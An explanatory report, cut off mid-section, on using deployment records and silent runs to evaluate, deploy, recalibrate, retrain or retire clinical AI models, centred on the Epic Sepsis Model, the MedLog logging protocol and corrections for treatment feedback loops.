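# Using deployment records to compare clinical AI models and to decide when to deploy, retrain or retire them

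## What do deployment records contain, and which decisions rest on them?

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) models to estimate patients' risk of particular events, read scans, draft notes and extract facts from charts. A typical risk model uses data from the electronic health record, such as age, vital signs and laboratory results, to produce a score that ranks patients by their risk of, for example, cardiac arrest or sepsis (an uncontrolled response to infection that damages the organs). Each time a model runs, the hospital can store a deployment record: the model's version, the time, the patient, the inputs, the output and, if known, the clinicians' response and the outcome. A team can use these records to judge whether the model is worth running and whether another would do better.

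### One sepsis score, from prediction to outcome

The health-record company Epic Systems makes the Epic Sepsis Model, which Dutta, McMurry and colleagues suspect is the most widely used machine-learning model in health care (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, 2026). Its second version scores every adult in an emergency department or hospital bed from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. By August 2025 it ran in 731 hospitals, according to Epic's figures in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

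In an invented example, a 68-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department at 10:00. At 13:15 the model returns a score of 31, which is above the hospital's alert threshold of 25, so a warning opens on the doctor's screen. The doctor orders a lactate test and blood cultures at 13:40 and starts antibiotics at 14:10. By 16:00 the patient's blood pressure has dropped, and her SOFA score, a measure of organ failure, has risen by two points.

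The model's log does not record whether the patient had sepsis. Some days later, a database query searches the health record for the criteria of Sepsis-3, the most common definition in clinical research. These are a body-fluid culture and at least two doses of antibiotics close together, with a SOFA rise of two points or more between 48 hours before and 24 hours after the suspected infection. The query finds them all and sets the onset at 16:00. The model's score of 31 counts as a true alert only after this step, with a lead time of two hours and 45 minutes. Across the four US health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the median lead time ranged from 1.9 to 10.3 hours.

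The outcome label, the recorded event against which a team judges a prediction, therefore depends on a rule that someone chose. Dutta and colleagues applied three such rules to the same 198,494 hospital visits at Mass General Brigham in Boston. Sepsis-3 identified 5,832 visits as sepsis, a rule modelled on the federal quality measure SEP-1 identified 2,366, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's surveillance definition identified 3,881. The invented patient's alert could be true under one rule and false under another, so a record that contains only "sepsis: yes" is incomplete without the name of the rule.

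### The decisions a team faces

A team responsible for a model can take eight actions. It can put the model live, which means showing its output to clinicians, or keep a live model as it is. It can change the alert threshold, recalibrate the model by adjusting its output scale without refitting it, or retrain the model by refitting it on newer or more local data. It can replace the current model with a candidate model, pause the model while someone investigates a fault, or retire it, which means a planned and permanent removal from clinical use.

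These moves take very different amounts of work. A new threshold is a change of one number, though the right number varies by site. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Wong and colleagues had to set it at 14 at the University of Michigan and at 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Replacement took more work. All four of their health systems fitted Epic's second version to their own past patients, switched the alerts over to it and left the first version running in the background, hidden from clinicians. A team can also write a rule in advance for when to pause a model. On PACS-AI, an open platform for imaging models at six Canadian hospitals, a model returns to a silent run (running on live patients while hiding its output from clinicians) if the gap in its performance between patient groups exceeds a set limit. If the problem persists, the hospital goes back to the earlier version (Kadoury, Hussin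 and colleagues, 2026, *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform*).

Deployment records lead to decisions only if someone is assigned to read them. In *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (2025), Keyes, Callahan and colleagues ask that Stanford Health Care's monitoring plan for each system specify from the start the metrics, the review dates, the person who must act when a metric changes and the action to take. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, assigns the reading to senior clinicians and safety teams, who review alert rates, clusters of clinician overrides, IT tickets and near-miss reports every week or month, and again after any incident or software update.

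### The nine fields of a MedLog record

Hospital audit logs already record who opened which chart and when, but not what an AI model did. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposed MedLog, a protocol that creates one record each time a model runs. The idea comes from syslog, the standard that computers and network devices use to report events to a central server. Harvard's Zitnik Lab publishes MedLog as an open protocol (*MedLog*, 2026). The table shows how MedLog's nine fields apply to the 13:15 score.

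| Field | What it holds | Entry for the invented patient |
|---|---|---|
| Header | Event identifier, server, timestamps, protocol version | An identifier; 13:15; the time at which the system fetched the inputs |
| Model | Model and version, with references to its documentation | Epic Sepsis Model, version 2, this hospital's own fit |
| User | The person, service or process that called the model | The scheduled job that runs every 15 minutes |
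| Target | The patient, claim or other subject of the output | Her patient identifier |
| Inputs | The data supplied to the model, or pointers to them | Age, vital signs and laboratory results as they stood at 13:15 |
| Artifacts | Intermediate products such as reasoning traces, retrieved documents, uncertainty estimates (optional) | How much each input added to the score |
| Outputs | What reaches a human reader | The score of 31 and the alert |
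| Outcomes | Clinical actions and patient results that the team can link to the output | Cultures at 13:40, antibiotics at 14:10, Sepsis-3 onset at 16:00 |
| Feedback | Ratings or comments from users | "Already suspected infection", if the doctor writes it |

Much of this does not exist yet at 13:15, so MedLog builds the record in stages. Zitnik Lab's *MedLog API Specification* defines one message that opens the run and separate later messages for an artifact, an output, an outcome or a piece of feedback, each with identifiers that tie it to the run. The first message goes out before the model produces anything, so a record exists even when the model fails. A log of only successful outputs can leave out many patients. At the Montreal Heart Institute, 92 of 607 runs of the angiography models on PACS-AI failed, all because the study contained no images of the kind the model needed.

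In the schema, outcomes include what the doctor did in response to an alert, and feedback includes what the doctor thought of it. A team that collects only ratings has no record of whether doctors acted on the alerts.

Noori and colleagues tried the protocol in four places:

| Site | What the model does | Days | Patients | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, University Hospital of Bern | Warns of circulatory and respiratory failure | 114 | 212 | 223,840 |
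| Hospital for Tropical Diseases, Ho Chi Minh City | Predicts worsening tetanus from a pulse sensor | 289 | 15 | 3,406 |
| University of California San Diego Health | Answers chart questions for SEP-1 reports (a language model) | 89 | 60 | 3,766 |
| Mount Sinai Health System, New York | Predicts missed appointments | 244 | 791,319 | 2,914,264 |

The number of records is a poor guide to the amount of evidence. The Bern model, BEACON, recomputed its scores every five minutes, so 212 admissions produced more than a thousand records each. Consecutive scores for one patient are nearly the same observation, so Noori and colleagues calculated their margins of error by resampling whole patients. In Ho Chi Minh City the system wrote a record only when the predicted probability passed 50%. Such a log can show how many alerts were correct but not, on its own, how many deteriorating patients the model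 missed. In San Diego each record is one call to the language model, which answered every question seven times and took the majority answer. The answers agreed with one another 95.4% of the time on average, which measures their consistency but not their accuracy.

The Bern records led the team to stop sending doctors alerts from the first hour after admission, without changing the model. Clinicians had complained of frequent alarms just after admission, and the log showed that 16.5% of all alarms fell in that first hour, when a doctor is usually at the bedside anyway. The rate was about the same for patients who later deteriorated and for those who did not.

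MedLog had forerunners inside single hospitals. *DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) described the system that Stanford built to run its researchers' models inside Epic's health record. The system saved each prediction in a database with identifiers, timestamps and the input features. A small program for each model checked the health record on a schedule and attached the outcome once it was observable, such as whether a patient had been readmitted within 30 days. A dashboard tracked accuracy, overall and by patient group, as well as shifts in inputs and outcomes. Corbin and colleagues regarded a statistically significant and clinically meaningful change as a sign that a model might need retraining or decommissioning. Unlike MedLog, the system had no field in its prediction records for what the clinician did in response.

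### Which decision fails when a field is empty

Without the **model version**, a team cannot tell which model made the predictions it is judging, so it cannot decide whether to replace that model. At Wong and colleagues' four sites, both versions of a sepsis model scored the same patients, and the older version did worse at every site. A log without a version field would have mixed the two sets of predictions, and the combined results would have described neither version. A team also needs the version to make a sound decision about whether to keep a model after a vendor's update or go back to the earlier one. For language models, the name and version number are not enough. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that the system also changes when someone edits its instructions, its tools or the record templates it reads, so the version entry has to cover these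 too. The log should also list the alert threshold and any rule for silencing alerts alongside the version.

**Input snapshot.** Retraining a model and replaying logged inputs through a candidate model both depend on this field. Rebuilding the inputs later from the hospital's data warehouse is risky, because the warehouse may contain values that had not reached the live system when the model made its prediction. Corbin and colleagues suspected this mismatch was one reason their twelve laboratory-test models did worse in live use than on past data. For example, the AUROC (a measure of ranking explained below) of their model for abnormal sodium results fell from 0.79 to 0.71.

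Stored inputs can also help a team avoid unnecessary retraining. Clalit Health Services in Israel used a model to choose chronically ill patients for nursing follow-up. In mid-2023, its monitoring detected drift in one input, the blood enzyme LDH. The laboratories had adopted a new test kit that March, which caused the drift. When the team reran the model with and without a correction for the kit, the predicted risk differed by more than one percentage point for only about 1% of patients after 18 months. Because the effect was so small, correcting the input makes more sense than refitting the model.

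A team whose deployment records lack outcomes can still count alerts, notice a broken data feed and pause the model. But it cannot justify deploying the model on grounds of accuracy, and it has nothing to recalibrate or retrain the model against. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of methods for detecting and correcting degraded systems, puts missing and delayed labels first in its list of challenges.

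**Clinician response.** When alerts come hours before sepsis but patients fare no better, a team needs to know how clinicians responded in order to choose a remedy. If nobody acts on the alerts, the remedy is a new workflow or a higher threshold. If clinicians act but the action does not help, it is perhaps retirement. The team also needs the responses to spot cases in which early treatment prevented the sepsis and so made a correct alert look false. Responses are hard to collect in full. In Ho Chi Minh City, clinicians annotated 1,105 of the 3,406 records. At the Montreal Heart Institute, ratings covered 14.9% of returned reports, and 78.1% of the ratings were positive. Kadoury and colleagues caution against treating the 78.1% as accuracy, because clinicians look more often at flagged and discordant cases than at the rest.

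### Five measures on 1,000 patients

The usual measures of performance all come from matching outputs to outcomes. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran Epic's second version silently in three hospitals around Boston, with the threshold of 25 that Epic recommends for a first evaluation. Scaled down from 31,951 hospital stays to 1,000 patients with one stay each, their results look like this:

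| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 20 | 120 | 140 |
| No alert | 13 | 847 | 860 |
| Total | 33 | 967 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the event whom the model flags, here 20 of 33 (62% before rounding to whole patients). *Specificity* is the share of patients without the event whom it does not flag, here 847 of 967, or 87.6%. Moving the threshold to improve one usually worsens the other, so they are the figures to examine when setting a threshold or deciding whether to go live. At Mass General Brigham, a threshold of 9 flagged 82.4% of Sepsis-3 cases and 19.3% of patients without Sepsis-3.

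*Positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of alerts followed by the event: 20 of 140, or 14.5% in the full data. Nurses and doctors notice PPV most directly, since they get six false alerts for each true one, and it bears on whether to keep a model live or raise its threshold. PPV depends on how common the event is. If only 1% of these patients developed sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 5%.

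*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the model scores a random patient with the event above a random patient without it. The table's 33 sepsis patients and 967 others make 31,911 pairs. Tuttle and colleagues' AUROC of 0.86 means that the sepsis patient has the higher score in about 27,400 of them. Random scores would give 0.5. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it doesn't help in choosing one. It matters for decisions about retraining and replacement because changing the threshold or rescaling the scores can't correct a model that ranks patients in the wrong order.

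*Calibration* is agreement between predicted risks and observed event rates, and teams check it before recalibrating a model. The table cannot show calibration, and Dutta and colleagues note that a raw sepsis score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. The New York appointment model does predict a probability. It predicted that 31.7% of patients with evening visits would miss them, but 58.5% did. Evening visits were only 2,122 of the 2.9 million records, so the error had little effect on the overall figures, but a clinic that relied on the prediction to overbook its evenings would book far too few patients.

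All five figures depend on what counts as one case. The table counts each patient once, using the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. But clinicians get alerts one at a time through the day, so Tuttle and colleagues also took a reading every hour, using the highest score of the previous two hours, and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours. On the same stays, the PPV dropped to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one, and the AUROC dropped to 0.62. A team deciding whether its wards can live with the alerts needs the hourly figures.

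### What the log leaves out

None of these measures shows whether patients are better off, because a log of the model's use cannot contain what would have happened without it. The Bern pilot ran inside a randomised trial of BEACON, but its records came only from the arm with the alerts on, so they leave out the control patients, who could show what care looks like without the alerts. Noori and colleagues concede that their records establish that events happened close together in time but may not establish that one caused the other, since an alarm and a blood test can both follow from the same deterioration. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) make a related point about self-driving cars in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, arguing that incident reports that work well for monitoring are not enough on their own to rank the systems.

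Other outcomes exist but arrive late. Clalit's model predicts hospital admission over the following year, so a team must wait about a year to learn how well it performed this month. A patient may also go to a different hospital, and a query of the first hospital's records will not find the event.

The records also depend on what a hospital chooses to log. If it stores full records only for high-risk cases, it will have few records of the lower-risk cases in which a slow failure might first appear. A doctor who consults a chatbot on a personal phone leaves the hospital no record.

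It is harder to notice that some outcomes are recorded only for patients who were tested. Sepsis-3 requires a culture and antibiotics, so a septic patient who was never cultured is counted among the 967 in the table above. In Bern, circulatory failure required a lactate above 2 mmol/L. The earlier study behind that model had excluded time points with no lactate measurement as ambiguous, in both training and testing, and had found that how often staff took measurements had only a minor effect. The live records included the untested hours, and the effect was large. Among patients who went on to circulatory failure within eight hours, BEACON's average predicted risk fell from 0.18 when the last lactate was under two hours old to 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. A doctor who saw the score fall would have had reason to feel reassured, even though only the age of the blood test had changed.

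## What should a silent run show before a model goes live?

A silent run gives a team its first evidence of how a model performs on its own patients in live use. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, list other names for it, including silent trial and shadow evaluation. They describe the lack of local evidence on performance, equity and safety as a major gap in what hospitals know about AI. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found that nobody has yet standardised this stage.

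### From a frozen version to a decision

Mass General Brigham ran version 2 of Epic's sepsis model silently in its nine hospitals in 2024. Dutta and colleagues' study of the run, published in April 2026, is a useful guide to the procedure.

1. Freeze the model. The hospitals had fitted it to about 250,000 visits from January to May 2023. During the test, from 17 March to 31 August 2024, they did not change the version, the training settings or the calibration.
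2. Fix the outcome label and the threshold rule. The team chose its three sepsis definitions and checked its database queries against 35 patient charts. It also set rules for picking thresholds: one had to catch at least 80% of cases, one had to reach a PPV of at least 15%, and one had to give the best balance of sensitivity and specificity. A team that picks a threshold only after browsing the results will tend to pick one that got lucky.
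3. Log live scores, including runs that failed. At Mass General Brigham, the health record stored the scores where clinicians could not see them.
4. Wait for outcomes. For sepsis this takes days, and for Clalit's admission model a year.
5. Decide. The team compares the results with limits it wrote down beforehand. It then goes live, repairs the model and runs it again, or drops it.

The outcome label in step 2 has to include a clock time. Mass General Brigham dated Sepsis-3 onset from the culture or the antibiotics, whichever came first. That rule moves the invented patient's onset from 16:00 to 13:40, the time of her cultures, and cuts the lead time of her 13:15 alert from two hours and 45 minutes to 25 minutes.

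### Why past data are not enough

Most teams first test a model on records from a research data warehouse. Corbin and colleagues only suspected that the mismatch between such records and live data had hurt their models, but *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) measured its effect at the University of Michigan. The model there predicts infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that patients often catch in hospital. The team scored the same 26,864 hospital stays twice, and the AUROC was 0.767 with live data and 0.783 with warehouse data extracted afterwards. A warehouse test on the previous year's patients had given 0.778, so a year of changes in patients and practice, including the pandemic, did not worsen the model's ranking of patients. Using the live data feed lowered the AUROC by 0.016, although that gap was small enough to be chance.

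The causes were ordinary data problems. Data took between a day and a week to reach the warehouse, so the team built a faster live feed with a delay of up to eight hours. Patients' medication history came partly from each source and was affected most. When Ötles and colleagues replaced the live medication history with the warehouse version, the AUROC for the first half of the study rose from 0.769 to 0.787. A fault in the admissions feed also left the model without scores on 10 of 356 days. For 46 stays, the live and warehouse scores differed by more than half the scale, and 41 of those stays had many days without a live score. Because 46 stays have little effect on an average over 26,864, the largest disagreements are worth reviewing one by one.

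A silent run can also catch a complete failure. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, tested a model that uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney will need surgery. On past images its AUROC was 0.90. On 523 kidneys in the silent run it was 0.50, the same as guessing, and the model flagged every kidney. The new patients were younger, and the obstruction was more often on the right side, so the team added age and side to the model, but the AUROC rose only to 0.51. The main fault was the file format, which had changed from JPEG in the old images to PNG in the new ones. Saving the new images as JPEGs brought the AUROC to 0.85.

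The team then retrained the model on data that included the silent-run images and tested it on 711 kidneys from a second silent run, where it scored 0.91. The team needed a second run because it had already used the first set of patients to find and fix the fault.

Some defects are easier to find before a model receives any patient data. When Kadoury and colleagues audited the models on PACS-AI, they found echocardiography tools that lacked the component that sorts images by view, and a description file that named the wrong type of scan.

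### What the sepsis test found

Dutta and colleagues began with 207,489 visits and excluded those shorter than an hour, which left 198,494. They counted each visit once, using its highest score before sepsis onset or discharge. The table gives the Sepsis-3 results at the best-balanced thresholds for all patients and for patients admitted through the emergency department.

| | All visits, threshold 9 | Admitted from emergency, threshold 18 |
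|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 82.4% | 69.4% |
| PPV | 11.4% | 19.5% |
| Visits evaluated per true case | 8.7 | 5.1 |
| Share of visits flagged | 21.2% | 35.7% |

At the threshold of 9, the median lead time was 3.4 hours, but for a quarter of the cases it was under an hour. The AUROC was 0.89 under the Sepsis-3 definition and differed under the other two definitions and between patient groups.

Whether these numbers are good enough depends on how much harm a false alert does. A decision-curve analysis makes that judgement explicit by calculating the net benefit of the model over a range of answers. If clinicians would want to assess any patient whose risk is at least *p*, then

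net benefit = (true alerts − false alerts × *p* / (1 − *p*)) / number of patients.

At the threshold of 9, every 1,000 visits produce about 24 true alerts and 187 false ones. Clinicians who would assess 19 patients without sepsis to find one with it have a *p* of 5%, so each false alert counts as 1/19 of a true one. The net benefit is then about 14 per 1,000 visits, equivalent to finding 14 septic patients with no false alerts. At a *p* of 10% it drops to about 3, and at 20% it is negative, so having no alerts would be better. For any fixed alert threshold, the net benefit is zero when *p* equals the PPV, which is 11.4% here.

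Dutta and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the published curve, which covers all thresholds. The model had a net benefit only where false alerts do little harm, and its PPV did not exceed 50% at any score.

### Did the model beat the doctor to it?

Health records include what clinicians do. A lactate order, for example, often means that a doctor already suspects sepsis. If a model's score rises because of that order, the alert may be correct but give the doctor no new information. Data on clinical activity can be highly predictive. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of about 42.9 million hospitalisations in which models using only administrative and care-team activity data performed nearly as well as published models that used the full record.

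*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test for this problem. It used 77,582 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, scored by the first version of Epic's model, and excluded every score made after clinicians had started to act.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
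| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first order for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or lactate | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 84.8% of sepsis cases, clinicians had placed one of these orders before the patient met the criteria. Earlier scores also have less data behind them, which could make any model do worse, so Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, but by less than Epic's. Missing data probably explain part of Epic's drop, and reliance on clinicians' behaviour explains some of the rest.

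Dutta and colleagues applied the test to version 2. Counting only scores before the first blood culture or antibiotic order left the AUROC for Sepsis-3 unchanged, but this restriction removed little because they had already defined onset as the time of the culture or antibiotics. Counting only scores before the first lactate order reduced the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. They conclude that performance did not degrade significantly before clinicians recognised sepsis, which is hard to reconcile with the lactate result.

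The fall from 0.89 to 0.75 may still overstate the problem. The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises PPV across thresholds, rose from 0.24 to 0.38. That measure tends to rise with the share of patients who have the event, so the patients with scores before a lactate order probably included a larger share with sepsis. Yang and colleagues warn that restricting the data in this way changes the mix of patients, so the drop does not measure how much the model depends on clinicians. They also cite an evaluation of an updated Epic model in which counting only scores before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order lowered the AUROC slightly, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90.

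On this evidence, version 2 is much better than version 1 at finding sepsis that nobody has yet acted on, but it is uncertain how large its advantage over the doctor is. A team can reduce the uncertainty by deciding in advance which orders count as suspicion of sepsis, how to handle patients who have no such order, and how to count lactate tests that a triage protocol triggers automatically.

Lead time needs the same care. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians at three medical centres read vignettes from eight real sepsis cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 time. A model that alerts three hours before that time could therefore be four hours later than the clinicians.

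### Writing the go-live rule

The limits in the next table are invented, and each hospital has to choose its own. The right-hand column shows the result of applying them to the Mass General Brigham results at the threshold of 9.

| Criterion | Example limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PPV | At least 10% | 11.4%: pass |
| Workload | At most 2 flagged patients per nurse per shift | About 2.5: fail |
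| Lead time | Median of at least 2 hours before the first culture or antibiotic | 3.4 hours: pass |
| Performance before clinicians act | AUROC of at least 0.70 before the first lactate order | 0.75: pass |
| Patient groups | Sensitivity in every group within 10 points of the overall figure | Too few cases to judge in the smallest group |
| Outcome events | At least 223 sepsis cases | 5,832: pass |

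The minimum PPV should depend on what the alert triggers. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that 60% might balance alert fatigue against better decisions. Version 2 never reached 50%, so a hospital that required 60% would never switch it on. A PPV of 10% is defensible if the alert only asks a nurse to spend a few minutes checking a chart, but far too low if it directly prompts antibiotics.

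The workload figure assumes an emergency nurse who takes on 12 new patients in a 12-hour shift. If they resemble the study's patients, 21.2% of them, or about 2.5, will cross the threshold at some point in their visit. One flagged visit in 8.7 is a true case, so the nurse would see one about every three or four shifts. Repeated alerts for the same patient would add to the load. The team can get a better count from the silent log by applying its rule for silencing repeats to the stored scores and matching each remaining alert to the nurse on duty.

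A higher threshold would fix the workload. At a sensitivity of 60%, Dutta and colleagues found a PPV of 20%, which works out to about 9% of visits flagged and one alert per nurse per shift. It would also miss about seven more sepsis cases per 1,000 visits. Net benefit can settle the choice. For clinicians who accept 19 false alerts per true one, both thresholds have a net benefit of about 14 per 1,000 visits. For those who accept only nine, the higher threshold has a net benefit of about 10, compared with 3 for the lower one.

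Subgroup results can look reassuring even when they are based on too few cases to be informative. In the second silent run of the kidney model, Kwong and colleagues found a sensitivity of 100% for girls, with a confidence interval from 100% to 100%. But the data included only six obstructed kidneys from girls, and detecting all six is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 54%.

### How many events are enough?

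The usual rules of thumb call for at least 100 patients with the event and 100 without, or 200 of each for a calibration curve. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) treat these only as a starting point, because the number needed also depends on the model and the setting. When they simulated a perfectly calibrated model, samples of 100 patients gave very different curves. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the observed risk ranged from about 0 to 30%.

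A team can calculate its own number instead. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2024), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, give formulas for measures such as sensitivity and PPV. For sensitivity,

events needed = *S* × (1 − *S*) / *SE*²,

where *S* is the expected sensitivity and *SE* is the standard error the team will accept. For a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 5 percentage points, *SE* is 0.05 / 1.96, or 0.0255. With the Mass General Brigham sensitivity of 82.4%, the calculation is 0.824 × 0.176 / 0.0255², which gives 223 sepsis cases. Since 2.9% of visits involved sepsis, that takes about 7,600 visits.

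| Target | Sepsis cases (approx.) | Visits (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of 0.89, ± 0.05 | 44 | 1,500 |
| PPV of 11.4%, ± 2 points | 134 | 4,600 |
| Sensitivity of 82.4%, ± 10 points | 56 | 1,900 |
| Sensitivity of 82.4%, ± 5 points | 223 | 7,600 |
| Sensitivity of 82.4%, ± 3 points | 620 | 21,100 |

The AUROC stabilises long before the sensitivity does, so a team that watches only the AUROC will end the silent run too early. A team that plans to show clinicians the score as a percentage risk needs even more data, because Whittle and colleagues expect the calibration slope (how well predicted and observed risks agree across the range) to require the largest sample in most cases.

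The formula also depends on a guess at the local sensitivity. If the true value is 60%, the same margin requires 369 cases. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) describes a way to account for this uncertainty. The team states a range of plausible values and chooses a sample large enough to have, say, a 90% chance of reaching the margin it wants.

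Mass General Brigham records 7,600 visits in less than a week. Its two critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly serve rural areas, had 102 Sepsis-3 cases together in five and a half months, so they would need about a year to reach 223. Even a large hospital should run the model silently for longer than the count requires, because a fault can appear late. The feed fault at Michigan began in mid-December, five months into the run.

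### Responses and benefits

A silent run cannot show whether nurses will respond to alerts, because nobody receives them. Teams can gather some indirect evidence. Kwong and colleagues found that their tool took under a minute to produce a prediction, and they gave families a questionnaire about the use of AI in their care. But favourable survey answers are weak evidence of how nurses will respond when eight out of nine alerts are wrong.

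A silent run cannot show whether patients will benefit, because its alerts don't change anyone's care. Dutta and colleagues say that good statistical performance at this stage does not necessarily mean clinical benefit, which a team can establish only with a comparison group, ideally in a randomised trial.

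## How do the records change once clinicians act on the model?

During a silent run nobody sees the alerts, so each deployment record shows what happened to the patient under ordinary care. After go-live, a doctor may respond to an alert and prevent the event that the model predicted. The record then contains an alert with no event after it, as it would after a false alarm. Researchers call such treatment a *confounding medical intervention*. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) calls it "interfering" instead, because the predictions change which patients get the treatment but, strictly speaking, do not confound the relationship between treatment and outcome.

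### The same model before and after go-live

In an invented example, a model scores 1,000 patients and alerts on 100 of them. Without treatment, 40 of those 100 would have the event, as would 18 of the other 900. Once the model is deployed, doctors treat all 100 patients with alerts, and the treatment prevents 20 of the 40 events.

| | Nobody acts on alerts | Doctors treat after alerts |
|---|---|---|
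| Alert, event | 40 | 20 |
| Alert, no event | 60 | 80 |
| No alert, event | 18 | 18 |
| No alert, no event | 882 | 882 |
| PPV | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 69% | 53% |
| Specificity | 93.6% | 91.7% |
| Negative predictive value | 98% | 98% |

Negative predictive value (NPV), the share of patients without an alert who do not have the event, is the only one of the four measures that stays the same. The model gave every patient the same score in both columns, but its PPV halved because the treatment worked.

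Net benefit also falls, from 25 per 1,000 patients to zero for clinicians who want to assess anyone with a risk of at least 20%. A team that applied its go-live rule to the live records would conclude that the model was no better than no alerts, although it had prevented 20 events.

A worse model whose alerts everyone ignored could also produce the right-hand column, with 20 events among 100 alerts and 18 among the patients it did not flag. Outcomes alone can't distinguish the two cases, but the clinician-response field can help. If no patient with an alert received any extra care, the alerts cannot have prevented any events, and the low PPV reflects the model's actual performance.

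Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated how much acting on alerts can distort a model's measured performance. They took a published hospital model with an AUROC of 0.86 and altered the records as if doctors had treated more and more of the patients with alerts, with increasing success. The AUROC fell as low as 0.24, far below the 0.5 expected from random scores, although the model's scores had not changed. This happened because the simulated treatment removed events among high-scoring patients but left those among low-scoring ones.

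Acting on a prediction can also make a model look better than it is. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that estimates survival in severe lung failure. Doctors use it to decide who gets ECMO, a scarce treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, and do not offer ECMO to anyone with a predicted survival below 10%. A patient with a stem-cell transplant gets a prediction of 9%, is therefore not offered ECMO, and dies. The death counts as a correct prediction, and a model retrained on such deaths would give the next such patient a survival chance of 0%. Where a high-risk score leads doctors to withhold treatment, a steady or rising PPV therefore does not show that the model is still accurate.

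### Adding the prevented events back

Ansari and colleagues propose a correction that puts the prevented events back into the count. If the model affects care only through its alerts, every event it prevented belongs to a patient with an alert. So

corrected PPV = *P*(*D* | *A*) − *CE*(*M*) / *P*(*A*).

Here *P*(*D* | *A*) is the PPV in the live records, and *P*(*A*) is the share of patients with an alert. *CE*(*M*), the causal effect of the model, is the event rate with the model in use minus the rate the same patients would have had without it. In the example, the event rate is 3.8% with the model and would have been 5.8% without it, so *CE*(*M*) is −0.02. The corrected PPV is 0.20 + 0.02 / 0.10 = 0.40, the same as before anyone acted on the alerts.

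The same quantity corrects sensitivity:

corrected sensitivity = 1 − *P*(*D* | no alert) × *P*(no alert) / (*P*(*D*) − *CE*(*M*)).

With the example's numbers, the corrected sensitivity is 1 − 0.018 / 0.058, or 69%. A similar formula restores the specificity to 93.6%. The NPV needs no correction, because doctors treat patients without an alert just as they would have without the model, so 18 of those 900 patients have the event either way.

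After go-live, however, nobody can observe the 5.8% event rate without the model. The simplest substitute is the event rate from the silent run, which is valid only if nothing but the model has changed since then. The formula divides any error in this rate by the alert rate, so a small error can greatly distort the PPV. For example, if the patients with alerts were healthier this year, so that the event rate without the model would have been 4.8%, the true PPV would be 30%. A team using last year's rate would still calculate 40%, so an error of one percentage point in the event rate would produce an error of ten points in the PPV.

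Ansari and colleagues therefore calculate *CE*(*M*) from the treatment. Some patients would get the treatment with or without the model, and some would not get it in either case, so the model has no effect on them. The model makes a difference only to patients whose treatment it changes, either by prompting treatment they would have missed or by steering it away from them. Adding up these groups gives

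*CE*(*M*) = (effect of treatment on those treated after go-live × share treated after) − (effect on those treated before go-live × share treated before).

In the example, doctors treated nobody before go-live. Afterwards they treated 10% of patients and lowered those patients' average risk by 20 percentage points, so *CE*(*M*) is −0.20 × 0.10, or −0.02. A hospital that already treated 5% of its patients and now treats 15%, with the same average effect, also gets −0.02. But its corrected PPV is the PPV the model would have if doctors still treated only the 5%, rather than nobody. This is the right figure to compare with the silent run, because patients received their usual care then too.

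Care may change in other ways when the model is introduced. If a new blood test leads doctors to treat more patients who have no alert, the live records no longer show how those patients would have fared under the earlier care. In that case, Ansari and colleagues use the event rate recorded before go-live among patients without an alert.

The formulas were tested on a million simulated patients and 100 simulated clinicians in four scenarios, ranging from a brand-new treatment to the arrival of a second tool that promoted the same treatment. When the share of patients treated rose by 16 percentage points, the uncorrected sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value and the uncorrected positive predictive value by about 65%. The corrected figures stayed close to the true values in all four scenarios. The area under the precision-recall curve was the least stable estimate, because few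 patients have scores above the highest thresholds.

### When the correction fails

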